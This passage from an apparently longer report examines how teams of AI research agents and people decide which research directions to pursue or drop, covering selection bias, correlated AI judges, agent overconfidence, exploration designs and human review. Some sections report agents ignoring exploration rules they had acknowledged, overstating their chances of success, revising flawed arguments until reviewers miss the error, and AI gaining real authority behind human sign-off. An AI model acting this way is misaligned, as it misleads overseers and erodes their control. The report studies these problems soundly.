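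The optimizer's curse weakens when some branches really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring options are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and still overrates the option it chose by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

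Generating more ideas also has a benefit when branches differ. Suppose true scores vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and trial error has the same standard deviation. The best-looking of ten branches will then appear to be worth about 0.72 but really be worth about 0.61. The best-looking of 100 will appear to be worth about 0.85 but really be worth about 0.68. With 100 branches, the team finds a better one but overrates it by about 0.18 instead of 0.11.

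### Shrinking estimates toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the team knows about branches in general. If true values are normally distributed around an average *μ* with standard deviation *τ*, the corrected value of an estimate *x* is

*μ* + *b*(*x* − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

The factor *b* is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. In the last example, *b* is one half, so 0.72 becomes 0.61 and 0.85 becomes 0.68.

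*SAGE* (2026) applies this correction to an AI-guided search for better prompts. In each cycle, the system promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain, then lowers its estimate of that gain toward the average across candidates. In the deployment data, noise was larger than the real variation between candidates, so the system discarded more than half of each winner's apparent lead over the average.

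If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the team picks the same branch but expects less of it. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others, because an uncertain option can score higher than a better-known one by luck, as titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Suppose a branch scores 0.60 in a thorough trial with an error of 0.05, and another scores 0.68 in a quick trial with an error of 0.20. With the same average and variation as before, the scores shrink to 0.58 and 0.54, which reverses their order.

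A team that has to commit now should choose the first branch. But there is still about a one in three chance that the second is better, so it may be worth another small test. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly argues that people should put effort during research into checking whether the option that looks best really is, and should penalize options for any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

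The correction is only as good as the assumed distribution of true values, and Ben-Haim asks where that distribution is supposed to come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to this choice, arguably more so after selection. The best correction also depends on the decision-maker's aim. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three possible aims and finds that they call for different methods.

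A research branch unlike any the team has tried is hard to judge. It has no obvious comparison group, and its first estimates are usually noisy, so the formula moves them strongly toward the average of more familiar work. This is a reasonable way to avoid being fooled, but a team that used it for every decision would rarely fund anything unfamiliar.

Noise also makes poor performers look worse than they are. The worst-looking of ten equally good branches is underrated by 1.54*s*, as much as the best-looking one is overrated. If the team keeps working on the winner, it will discover that it overrated that branch, but it won't discover that it underrated a branch it has dropped. Zollman's researchers had the same problem after dropping the better treatment.

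### Why ten judges can be worth less than two

Asking an AI for an estimate is cheap, so a laboratory could ask ten AI judges and average their answers. This works well if they make independent errors. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *m* judges is

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*).

The second term shrinks as the laboratory adds judges, but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below *rs*². With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and no number of them would reduce it more than two independent judges would. A single judge's favorite among 100 equally good branches is overrated by 2.51*s*. Averaging the ratings of ten of these judges reduces that to 1.86*s*, while ten independent judges would reduce it to 0.79*s*.

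Errors that judges share are harmful when they favor one kind of branch. If all the judges think the whole problem is easier than it is, every branch's estimate rises and the order stays the same. Kanke found signs of the harmful kind when six models each ranked sets of five proposed experiments. The models tended to rank obvious follow-ups to the original paper highly, and they put original experiments first less often than random picking would have. An agent's ranking also agreed more with judges from its own provider than with judges from other companies.

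Averaging still helped a little with forecasts. Kanke used the Brier score to measure how well the six models predicted which experiments would pass their thresholds. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The individual models scored between 0.179 and 0.216, and the average of their forecasts scored 0.179. Averaging therefore protects a laboratory that doesn't know which model is best, but here it did no better than the best model alone.

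### When a mistaken estimate is expensive

How much overrating a branch hurts depends on how much effort is available to divide. In the earlier example, approach A had a 0.6 chance of being right and approach B a 0.3 chance, and each worker on the right approach had a 50% chance of finding the answer. Suppose the planner instead believes the chances are 0.88 and 0.02, and sends each worker to the approach where they seem to add most to the chance of finding the answer.

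| Workers | Best split (A and B) | Planner's split | Success with best split | Success with planner's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 and 5 | 8 and 3 | 0.881 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 0 | 0.750 | 0.581 |

With eleven workers, this large mistake loses only 0.021. Even the overconfident planner expects a seventh worker on A to add very little, so it still assigns some workers to B. With five workers, it assigns nobody to B, and the loss is 0.169. The planner expects those five to succeed 85% of the time, so failure will probably be a surprise.

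Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when effort is scarce. Effort is scarce even in a laboratory with thousands of AI copies if each attempt needs a long training run.

### Measured overconfidence

The optimizer's curse can arise even when estimates are right on average, but AI agents' estimates of their own success are often too high before anyone selects among them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software tasks that required changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success once before the work started, three times during the work and once after seeing the finished code.

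| Model | Average estimate after seeing the code | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell success from failure. Their estimates separated the two slightly better before the work started, though the differences weren't statistically significant. In one example, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a detail it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

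The estimates made during the work matter most for pruning. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. Stopping work whenever Claude's confidence dropped would have thrown away successes at least as readily as failures. GPT's falling confidence was also uninformative. Gemini's estimates became somewhat better at separating successes from failures as the work went on.

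Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This cut the average overestimate from 39 to 26 percentage points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell equally on good and bad patches, so it got no better at telling them apart. Rescaling GPT's original estimates to match actual outcomes worked much better. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

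The three models also shared much of their optimism. In 87% of cases, they all agreed before the work started on whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99% at that stage, so nearly all of the unanimous predictions must have been of success. When the agents looked for bugs in finished code instead, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

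If an agent overrates every branch by the same amount, its ranking is still correct. But the inflated estimates mislead a team that uses them to decide whether any branch is worth funding, or when to stop. Shrinking the estimates toward their average doesn't remove the error, because the average is inflated too. To correct it, the team needs a record of how often similar predictions came true.

These models are now several releases old, and results for newer ones are more mixed. Kanke found that the three GPT models in that study and Muse Spark 1.3 were too optimistic about how often their experiments would pass, while the two Claude models were too pessimistic. A laboratory therefore can't correct every model by lowering its estimates. The tasks were also different, since these agents designed the experiments and set the thresholds themselves, so the results don't show that newer models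 are better calibrated in general.

### Approving too much or too little

A research plan can also look attractive because the judge misses its flaws. Ho and colleagues asked twelve models whether proposals reconstructed from conference submissions were methodologically sound. With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones on average. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. This cut approval of weak proposals to 19.9%, but it also cut approval of sound ones to 36.2%.

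The approval rates for sound and unsound proposals differ by about 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. The strict prompt therefore made the average model approve fewer proposals without making it better at distinguishing sound ones from unsound ones. Of the 1,099 proposals, 58% were sound. Among the proposals an average model approved, that share would rise to only about 63% with the standard prompt. It would rise to about 72% with the strict prompt, but the laboratory would lose almost two-thirds of the sound proposals.

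Some models did better. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6% of the weak proposals and approved 74.6% of the sound ones. With the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, rejecting 72.2% of the weak proposals and approving 66.4% of the sound ones. The best prompt depends on the model, so a laboratory would have to test prompts on proposals whose quality it already knows.

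The reviewers who labeled the proposals had seen the results of the research, but the models hadn't. To check whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues had twelve researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. The models have difficulty with subtle flaws, but they weren't approving plans at random. When Ho and colleagues gave sound proposals experiments that clearly didn't match their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

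### Six days on an open question

Estimates and approvals are only indirect evidence about when agents abandon a branch. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) watched agents make that decision over several days. The agents worked on the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so they couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for data in tables has become less accurate on new data.

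Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and separate credits for computing. They could read the web, rent processors, delegate work to subagents and request AI reviews of their drafts. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable final draft, but left the research to the agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

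The two agents started with hypotheses that the graders thought were reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas, and they ran hundreds of experiments without help. But both dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

The personality agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. A quick test of the first gave some encouraging results, so the agent stopped exploring after five hours and ignored the other two. It later gave up its planned main finding after one early test showed no effect. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could beat general-purpose methods. The grader called it "a huge leap"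 to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

A failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test would probably have missed a real effect. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working. A small test detects a working idea only 40% of the time but never gives a false positive. After the test fails, the chance that the idea works is still (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or about 38%. If the test detected working ideas 90% of the time, a failure would lower the chance to about 9%. The agents treated failures on weak tests as if the tests had been sensitive. Since they started with their most ambitious ideas, this left them with the least interesting ones.

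After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive this minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the runs and later ignored them. A minimum that another copy of the same model can waive offers little protection if both copies too readily judge exploration sufficient.

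After dropping good ideas too quickly, the agents stayed too long with poor ones. The AI reviewer they used to check their drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. During the extension, the personality agent did try a new method in a nine-hour test, but when the test failed, it recorded the result and ended its work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

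The agents learned from a rejection that the current paper was bad, but not what would be better. In the weak-to-strong project, by contrast, agents had a score for every attempt and could see when another approach had overtaken theirs. But feedback alone may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models, including Opus 4.8, didn't improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

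To check whether the failures came from the model or its software, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Like the first agent, this one ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. The first model had settled too early and left money unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its budget moving between hypotheses and began larger tests of one solution only when it had too little left to follow through. The $3,000 ran out after just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining.

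The evidence comes from two questions and five runs, including the pilots, and both models are now several releases old. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No people attempted the questions under the same limits, and the original authors had worked for much longer with far more computing. The software bug forced the detector agent to restart 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the results, since the two papers had similar faults.

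The instructions may have encouraged some of the behavior too. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, so writing up a negative result was one of the few ways to finish. An agent that was free to stop might have dropped the weak branch sooner, or it might have stopped on the first day.

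## How can a mixed team keep several directions alive?

Telling agents to keep exploring may not be enough, since the agents in the six-day experiments by Kirgis and colleagues eventually ignored their exploration rules. A team can instead build exploration into how it divides roles, information or money, so that exploring doesn't depend on an agent that already favors one branch.

### Reserving effort for exploration

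The simplest design reserves part of the team's resources for exploration. For the team with 300 agent-hours, putting everything into reweighting gave a 50% chance of success. If the team reserves 100 of those hours for interpretability, the chance rises to 1 − 0.54 × 0.85, or about 54%. If interpretability is hopeless, the team still has a 46% chance from 200 hours of reweighting, which is 4 percentage points lower than if it had reserved nothing.

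The system in *Iteris* gives exploration its own agent instead of a set number of hours. This agent starts each iteration by reading recent work, comparing a few possible routes and checking whether the current branch has shrunk to small follow-ups. It then writes advice that the planning agent can follow, change or reject. The developers separated the two roles because a planner that works from the project's own files may keep improving the route that already looks most natural, a problem they call route inertia.

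*Iteris* reports running the system for more than a hundred iterations on each of two open problems. One was whether a standard method for selecting columns of a matrix always makes a numerically stable choice for a certain kind of matrix. The agents first tried to prove that it does. Their proofs worked in the simplest cases but failed when the method had to select three columns, and the gap in the proof showed them how to build a counterexample. The agents did change direction here, but *Iteris* credits the failed proofs for the change, not the exploration agent.

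The developers did not report a run without the exploration agent. They compared the full system only with GPT-Pro, which they asked the same questions directly. GPT-Pro sketched the same kind of counterexample but left several steps unproved. The full system may therefore have helped more with finishing the proof than with finding the direction.

In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested their system with parts removed. The system keeps a pool of ideas for improving a program or a model. In each round, a language model sorts the pool into two to five groups of similar ideas, ranks the groups, and ranks the untested ideas within each group. For each parallel attempt, the model must then state whether the choice of group explores or exploits, and do the same for the choice of idea within that group. Grouping matters because ten variants of one method can look like ten directions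 in a plain list.

In one round of a task about selecting training data, two attempts went to the top-ranked group. One exploited within the group by taking the idea ranked first, and scored 0.119. The other explored by taking the idea ranked fifth out of six, and scored 0.377, matching the best result so far.

The removal tests used a single task, speeding up a calculation that language models rely on. The full system scored 90.5%, on a scale where 50% matches a reference program written by a person. Without the explore and exploit labels it scored 89.2%, and without the grouping and ranking it scored 85.9%. The standard error of the full system's average was 0.8 points, so the small drop without the labels could easily be chance. The larger drop is better evidence that grouping and ranking the ideas helps. Both tests measured the final score, though, which a team can improve without keeping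 more branches alive.

Breadth can also hurt performance. On the data-selection task, AIM averaged 61.8%, while a rival system that keeps refining its best program averaged 82.7%. Choi and colleagues suspect that careful tuning of one recipe works better on this task. They also work out when breadth should help. If *G* of *K* possible directions are good and nobody can tell which, a team that tries *C* of them has a chance of finding at least one good direction equal to 1 minus the chance that all *C* come from the other *K* − *G*.

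| Good directions out of 20 | Chance of finding one in 5 tries | Chance of finding one in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 10 | 98% | Almost 100% |

Doubling the number of directions therefore helps a lot when good ones are rare, but very little when they are common. The calculation assumes that one trial is enough to tell whether a direction is good. If the team must halve the length of each trial to run twice as many, it may try a good direction and fail to recognize it.

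### Different roles and slower sharing

An exploration agent adds little if it has the same preferences as the planner. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, tried to make agents differ. In their system, ASCollab, 16 agents search cancer data for new findings. Each has a fixed research style, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone, and an area of expertise that can change. In each of 40 rounds, every agent writes a report and other agents review it. The better half of the reports enter a shared archive when the round ends, so agents work for a while before they can read most of what the others have found.

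For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran agents with the same settings and computing budget but no archive and no directory of other agents. They took the 25 top-ranked findings from each system. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to remove duplicates to reach 25. The networked agents' top 25 contained no duplicates, and an expert rated their findings more novel and higher in quality.

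Sharing therefore increased variety in ASCollab but reduced it in Zollman's simulations, probably because the two groups shared different kinds of information. Zollman's researchers share evidence that favors one option. ASCollab's agents can see what others have already found, and reviewers score the agents' reports partly on originality, which gives the agents a reason to do something else. The jailbreak teams studied by Chen, Wen and Kirchner shared a leaderboard, and their methods soon converged. A team that wants variety might therefore show agents what others have tried but hold back the scores for a while, though neither project tested this.

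The comparison doesn't show that the varied research styles helped, because the isolated agents had them too. It also doesn't test whether waiting until the end of a round to share was better than doing so immediately. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is long out of date.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixtures of the two. It concludes that performance tends to rise and then fall as a group becomes larger or more diverse. New members bring ideas but also need coordination, and members who differ too much have trouble working together. Moderately sparse links work best among AI agents too. Groups can do better than any fixed network if their members start apart and add connections over time, which fits the earlier example of five isolated agents that compare results later.

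In a mixed team, AI agents can exchange results and agree on an approach before the people have begun to explore. Hemmatian and colleagues therefore suggest checkpoints at a pace that people can keep up with, but they present this as a conjecture that still needs testing. The agents could keep working and only wait until a checkpoint to combine their results, though good results would then spread more slowly.

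People can also help keep a group's ideas varied. In research by Shiiku and colleagues that the review describes, AI-only groups started out more diverse in a creative task, but mixed groups kept their diversity longer and eventually became the more diverse. The people tended to add new material, while the AI preserved continuity. This may be hard to reproduce when one person oversees many agents, because checking their output becomes a bottleneck and could leave that person little time to contribute unusual ideas.

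### Keeping failures and asking for help

A team needs to know what it tried before it can reconsider a branch it has dropped. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps permanent records of failed attempts. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with a mathematician and then starts several lines of work in parallel. AI reviewers must approve a line's final report before the system can mark it complete. If an agent can't satisfy them, the system marks the work as unfinished and tells the user why.

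In an example session, the user wants an upper limit on the area of a sofa that can turn both left and right around corners in a corridor. The system's search program is too slow. The coordinator reads the record of the failed attempt, explains the problem and asks whether the user has "a mathematical intuition for a better pruning strategy". Pruning here means ruling out parts of a calculation, not dropping a research branch. The user suggests a method and asks for work to start on other approaches while the current one continues.

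Asking for help this way brings in a person where the agents are weakest. Zheng and colleagues say that current models are far behind people at deciding how to respond to unexpected difficulties.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. It started one attempt to prove the statement and another to disprove it, and soon returned a proof that its own reviewer had marked as flawed. Lackenby noticed a clever strategy in the proof and realized he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof. He could not have rescued the strategy if the system had discarded the flawed proof.

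This is a single success, and some other users found the system less effective. Zheng and colleagues don't compare it with a version that deletes its failures. Lackenby thought it worked best for users who know the area, so a request for help is probably much less useful if nobody on the team has that expertise. Sometimes an agent also revises a flawed argument until the reviewer can no longer find the error, or the two get stuck in an endless cycle of revision and rejection.

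Keeping a record could even make a team more likely to settle on a direction too early. Palmer's study of stomach bacteria was a careful record of a failed search, and it discouraged other researchers for decades. To help a team return to an abandoned direction, a record should include the result, how the test worked and what it could have missed.

### Making proposals compete

A team could also avoid relying on one planner's judgment by having agents compete for resources. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, argue that a planner in charge of thousands of agents would need to know in advance which questions will be productive. Their system copies the way human science awards grants:

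1. A person called the mayor issues a call for proposals, with a brief, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Each lead agent in those labs writes either a proposal or a decline. A decline argues against doing the work, and the system keeps it on record.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and another whether it is a bet worth taking.
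4. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing time until the call's budget runs out. Any unspent money returns to a common pool.
5. Each successful lead agent directs a group of about 100 agents and reports the results.

The mayor sets the size of the pool and can rewrite the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, but never tells a lead agent what to work on. Some lead agents are mavericks or followers, like the searchers in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model, and others are skeptics who apply for money to check earlier results. The labs read one another's papers only at occasional conferences, so different approaches have some time to develop separately.

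Asaria and colleagues ran the system with about 10,000 agents, which produced roughly 150 proposals and a few tens of funded projects. The mayor asked only for better pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The labs chose to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch. One early lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether the compute used to train the small model should count against that gain.

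A different lab then proposed to rebuild the experiment and count that cost. It reported that the grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than one trained from scratch, and that reaching the same quality took about 30% less computing. Other labs got mixed results when they tested whether growing a model is still better with that cost included, and the mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

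The system therefore preserved a disagreement, but only within a single topic. The labs converged on growth after reading the literature, without being told to, and the mayor narrowed the work further by basing each new call on their papers. This may have been the right choice, since nobody knows what the neglected topics would have produced. The judge of boldness gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale, which could mean that bold proposals were rare or that the judge was too harsh. A later call that named no direction attracted proposals on other topics, so the wording of the calls probably matters a lot.

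Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have missed the question about counting costs, but they have not yet compared their system with a planner or with an unorganized group of agents using the same amount of computing.

Proposals are easy to produce, and one small call drew close to a hundred. With that many, the optimizer's curse is severe if the judges' scores are noisy. The system could charge for applications, limit the number from each lab or screen them before full review. It also needs to keep the labs' work separate. In one project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

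### Drawing lots near the funding line

Early success can attract more funding regardless of merit, so the design by Asaria and colleagues adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line when the judges can see a lead agent's reputation. Several human funders already use lotteries because reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) notes that the evidence for a real difference between adjacent scores is often weak.

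In the most common design, reviewers set a minimum standard and the funder draws at random from every proposal that meets it. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a weaker proposal can then win while a clearly stronger one loses. Other funders accept the top group, reject the bottom group and draw only from the middle.

A small difference in score can still greatly change a proposal's chance at the edges of that middle group. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) give an example with two awards. The top proposal gets one, and two others draw for the second, each with a 1/2 chance. If one extra review point lifts another proposal into the draw, its chance jumps from 0 to 1/3. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score instead. In one example, the chance is 0.6 less than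 twice the score, kept between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and 0.7 gives 80%.

Lotteries can protect applicants whom reviewers tend to underrate. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began using one for small grants in 2022. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 25% of applicants but only 19% of winners were non-white before the lottery. After four rounds, those shares were 35% and 34%. These interim figures have no comparison group, but they suggest that the lottery attracted more non-white applicants and removed most of the gap in success rates.

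Lotteries may also protect unfamiliar ideas. In Avin's simulations in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, funding that included random selection did significantly better than peer review on large epistemic landscapes. An earlier version, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found that choosing by past record was slightly better on small landscapes. But a lottery among proposals near the funding line can't help an unusual proposal that reviewers place far below it.

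Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to rescue one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have given a mean citation ranking 7.75 percentile points higher than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random from all the rejections.

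A team with a few spare hours might therefore do better to spend them on the next branch on its list than on one judge's favorite. However, the conference's reviewers might have been more careful if they had been choosing a single paper to rescue. Average citations are also a poor guide for a team that needs only one of its branches to succeed.

A lottery doesn't ensure a variety of topics either. If eight of ten proposals are about growth and two win, both winners will be about growth 62% of the time (8/10 × 7/9). To keep another topic alive, the team would have to reserve a place for it. AI labs could also improve their odds by submitting many similar proposals, so a lottery among agents probably needs a limit on entries. Preparing a proposal takes human scientists a lot of work, though, and *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) suggests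 that a lottery could reduce the effort they waste on competing.

Each of these designs addresses a particular failure and leaves others in place:

| Design | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate exploration agent | The planner keeps improving the current route | The planner ignores the advice |
| Grouped ideas with explore and exploit labels | Variants of one idea take up the whole budget | Nobody proposes the best direction |
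| Varied roles | Copies of one model make the same choices | The copies still share errors |
| Shared archive that rewards originality | Agents unknowingly repeat one another's work | Agents crowd around a successful result |
| Delayed sharing | One misleading result ends work on a branch everywhere | Good results spread slowly |
| Permanent record of failures | The team can't return to a branch it wrongly dropped | The record discourages anyone from trying again |
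| Requests for human help | Agents get stuck or give up too soon | Nobody available has the expertise |
| Competing proposals | One planner's estimate decides everything | The calls and judges favor the same topic |
| Lottery near the funding line | Reputation or tiny score differences decide which branches survive | Unusual proposals never reach the draw |

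## Who should decide what to pursue and what to drop?

Each of these designs still needs someone to decide which branch gets the next hundred hours. If a person checks every choice, the agents spend much of their time waiting, but if nobody checks, the team may learn about a bad choice only after spending the budget. So the team has to work out which choices a person should check.

### When is a review worth its cost?

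A person should review a choice if

gain in accuracy × cost of a mistake > cost of the review.

The gain in accuracy is how much more often the team chooses correctly because of the review. In TASTE, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and people matched them 77%. If each chose correctly at these rates, a review would raise accuracy by 17 percentage points.

At $22 per agent-hour, 100 hours on the wrong branch cost $2,200. A review would save 0.17 × $2,200 = $374 on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes a researcher one hour at, say, $100 an hour. A 20-hour trial risks only $440, and a review would save $75 on average. That is less than the researcher's hour costs, so the team should let the AI decide. A review breaks even when a mistake costs about $590, or 27 agent-hours.

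A mistake wastes hours, and if the team drops the only branch that would have worked, it also loses the result, which may be worth far more than $2,200. Abandoning a branch for good therefore deserves more review than trying one for a day.

The 60% and 77% measure agreement with experts, though, and experts can be wrong. Suppose a belief that experts share makes 9 of every 100 labels wrong. A reviewer with the same belief matches all nine of those labels, so only 77 − 9 = 68 of the reviewer's choices are right. A model without the belief could reject all nine and be right 60 + 9 = 69 times. Review would then make the choices slightly worse, even though the model's agreement rate is 17 points lower. This is an extreme case, since errors rarely fit such a neat pattern. If the experts' errors are independent, the true gap is wider than 17 points, as an earlier calculation showed. We can't tell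 from TASTE which case is closer to the truth.

A team can measure how much it gains from having a person review the AI's choices. The person and the AI choose separately, and the team sometimes funds both choices when they differ. If they disagree on 45 of 100 choices between two branches, and the team tests 20 of these disagreements and finds the person right in 14 and the AI in 6, then review raises the share of right choices by about 0.45 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.18. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, and the real gain could be anywhere from about zero to 0.34. The same tests also keep some unpopular branches going, so the money isn't wasted.

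### Too many choices for one person

Fast agents can produce more choices than one person can check. Suppose twenty choices arrive in a week, and each takes an hour to review. Ten commit 100 agent-hours each, and the other ten commit 40 each. A review saves $374 on a large choice and 0.17 × $880 = $150 on a small one, so every review saves more than the $100 it costs. But if the person has only ten hours, each hour spent on a small choice saves $150 instead of the $374 it could have saved on a large one, so the team should leave the small choices to the AI.

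Rushing through all twenty reviews may be worse. If half-hour reviews lower the person's accuracy to 68%, the gain falls to 0.08 and the twenty reviews save about $2,460 in total, compared with $3,740 for ten careful reviews of the large choices. The slides for *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) raise the possibility that people's judgment gets worse as they monitor more kinds of situation. The paper itself also shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

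A person can save more in ten hours by reviewing rules than by reviewing single choices. Suppose the agents apply one stopping rule to fifty 100-hour branches, and a better rule would make each decision 2 percentage points more accurate. Improving the rule saves 0.02 × 50 × $2,200 = $2,200, about six times as much as reviewing one branch.

Reviewers could also spend their time on their own research. In *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, Gans (2025) considers a firm with routine workers, who answer questions by extending what the firm already knows, and experts, who can either answer today's question or create new knowledge that makes later questions easier. The firm should use an expert on today's question only if the expert's advantage over a routine worker exceeds the value of the best new knowledge the expert could create. AI that improves the routine answers shrinks that advantage and frees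 experts to explore. AI that makes experts better at answering questions can instead keep them on today's questions, possibly slowing the growth of knowledge. A laboratory could have this problem if it gives its best researchers excellent tools for checking agents and they then spend all day checking.

### Signing off without deciding

A person who approves every choice can still have little control over what is chosen. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can always overrule an employee's proposal. But a manager who knows little about the options will usually accept the proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the employee real authority.

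In their model, the manager learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the employee does with probability *e*. An informed manager picks her favorite, and an uninformed one accepts whatever an informed employee suggests. If the manager is busy, so that *E* is 0.1, and *e* is 0.9, she picks the project herself 10% of the time and accepts the employee's suggestion 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to choose, so they do nothing.

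An AI that reads every result and briefs a busy researcher is in the employee's position. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still formally sign off. In *Atria Dawn*, people made the final choice in most decisions about methods, but that measures only their formal authority. Their real authority could have been much lower, since AI had usually proposed the option they chose.

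AI agents can also defer too much to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in experience and authority can stop a junior crew member from voicing concerns. Similarly, an agent could carry out a poor instruction without objecting, even though it understood the choice better than the person who made it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers give up formal authority partly to encourage employees, who investigate more when nobody can overrule them. AI agents probably need no such encouragement, but the people who work with them might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to study this. In this version, an organization wants the best project. Its AI identifies that project with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing.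 A person can also investigate, but this takes effort, and the person's favorite project gives the organization only a fraction *α* of the best project's value.

If the AI has authority, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. A more reliable AI therefore weakens the person's motive to investigate. In a simple version of the model, the person's chance of finding a good project is 1 − *E*, and the organization's expected payoff, as a share of the best project's value, is

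*E* + (1 − *E*)²*α*.

| AI's reliability (*E*) | Person's chance of finding a good project | Payoff if both want the same project (*α* = 1) | Payoff if the person's favorite is worth 60% as much (*α* = 0.6) |
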